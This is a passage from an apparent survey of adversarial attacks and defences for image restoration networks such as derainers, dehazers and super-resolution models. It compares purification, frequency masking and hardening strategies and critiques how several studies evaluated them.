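| Purification and fine-tuning | 34.9 | 32.2 | 32.5 |

Fine-tuning recovers most of the quality lost to purification. The defence also beats adversarial training, but this shows little, because adversarial training brought no benefit in this experiment. Adversarial training raised PSNR by several decibels for the derainers and dehazers, so it may have gone wrong.

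The PGD attack was also surprisingly weak. SimBA, which changes pixels by trial and error without gradients, lowered the undefended DISCNet to 20.6 dB, and C&W lowered it to 15.2 dB. An attack that uses gradients should normally do at least as much damage as one that doesn't, unless the one without gradients is allowed larger changes. The PGD results are therefore poor evidence of how robust the defence is. Song and colleagues also report clear improvements against the other attacks, but their attack formula includes only the restorer, not the purifier. Du and colleagues computed exact gradients through a diffusion defence and showed how much protection can disappear when an attack includes the purifier.

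Yue, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Real-World Image Super-Resolution against Adversarial Attacks*, try to remove perturbations by randomly discarding high frequencies. They found that attacks strengthen the highest frequencies in a super-resolution network's features. Their defence splits an image or feature map into wave patterns and gives each a value r, from 0 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest. It keeps every pattern below a randomly chosen threshold and randomly removes some of those above it. Higher frequencies are meant to be removed more often, but the printed formula keeps a pattern with probability r, so it would remove them less often. This is probably a mistake in the formula.

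Removing high frequencies also blurs fine texture, so a small classifier first checks the image's frequencies and skips the mask if it detects no attack. But an attacker can target the classifier too. A perturbed image that the classifier mislabels as clean would reach the network unmasked, and a perturbation built from lower frequencies might evade both the classifier and the mask. The spectral detector for tampered models has a similar weakness.

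### Which part to harden

The table compares the defences by how researchers tested them.

| Defence | Part meant to resist attacks | Test attack computed on | Attacks not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined derainer | Derainer | Derainer | LPIPS attack |
| Hardened segmenter | Segmenter | Segmenter, apparently | PGD, CW |
| PEARL | Derainer | Segmenter | PGD, CW |
| CARNet | Enhancer and detector | Not stated | Three detection attacks |
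| Fine-tuned dehazers | Dehazer | Dehazer | One or eight pixels |
| Purification and fine-tuning | Purifier and restorer | Restorer | All |

These choices can't be ranked fairly from the experiments, which used different attacks as well as different defences. The first-order formula gives a reason to harden both the restorer and the perception model, because the largest rise in the loss depends on J_fᵀ∇ℓ. Hardening the restorer reduces J_f, and hardening the perception model reduces ∇ℓ. If both were half as large in every direction, the largest rise in the loss would fall to a quarter of its original size.

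Hardening only the segmenter or only the derainer leaves the pipeline vulnerable. Suppose a segmenter can tolerate changes of 8 levels. MPRNet appeared to turn a change of one level into about 20, so an attack on an ordinary derainer could push the segmenter's input far beyond that limit. Hardening only the derainer can also fail, because even a derainer that doesn't magnify a perturbation may pass it on to an ordinary segmenter.

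CARNet's results on RUIE fit this argument, but its experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Testing four pipelines, one for each combination of ordinary and hardened versions of the two networks, would separate them. For each pipeline, the attacker would maximise ℓ(f(x + δ)) using that pipeline's own weights, run the attack from several random starts and keep the worst result for each image. Yu and colleagues have published their code, and adding SSeg's loss to their attack would mainly require one more backward pass through SSeg at each step.
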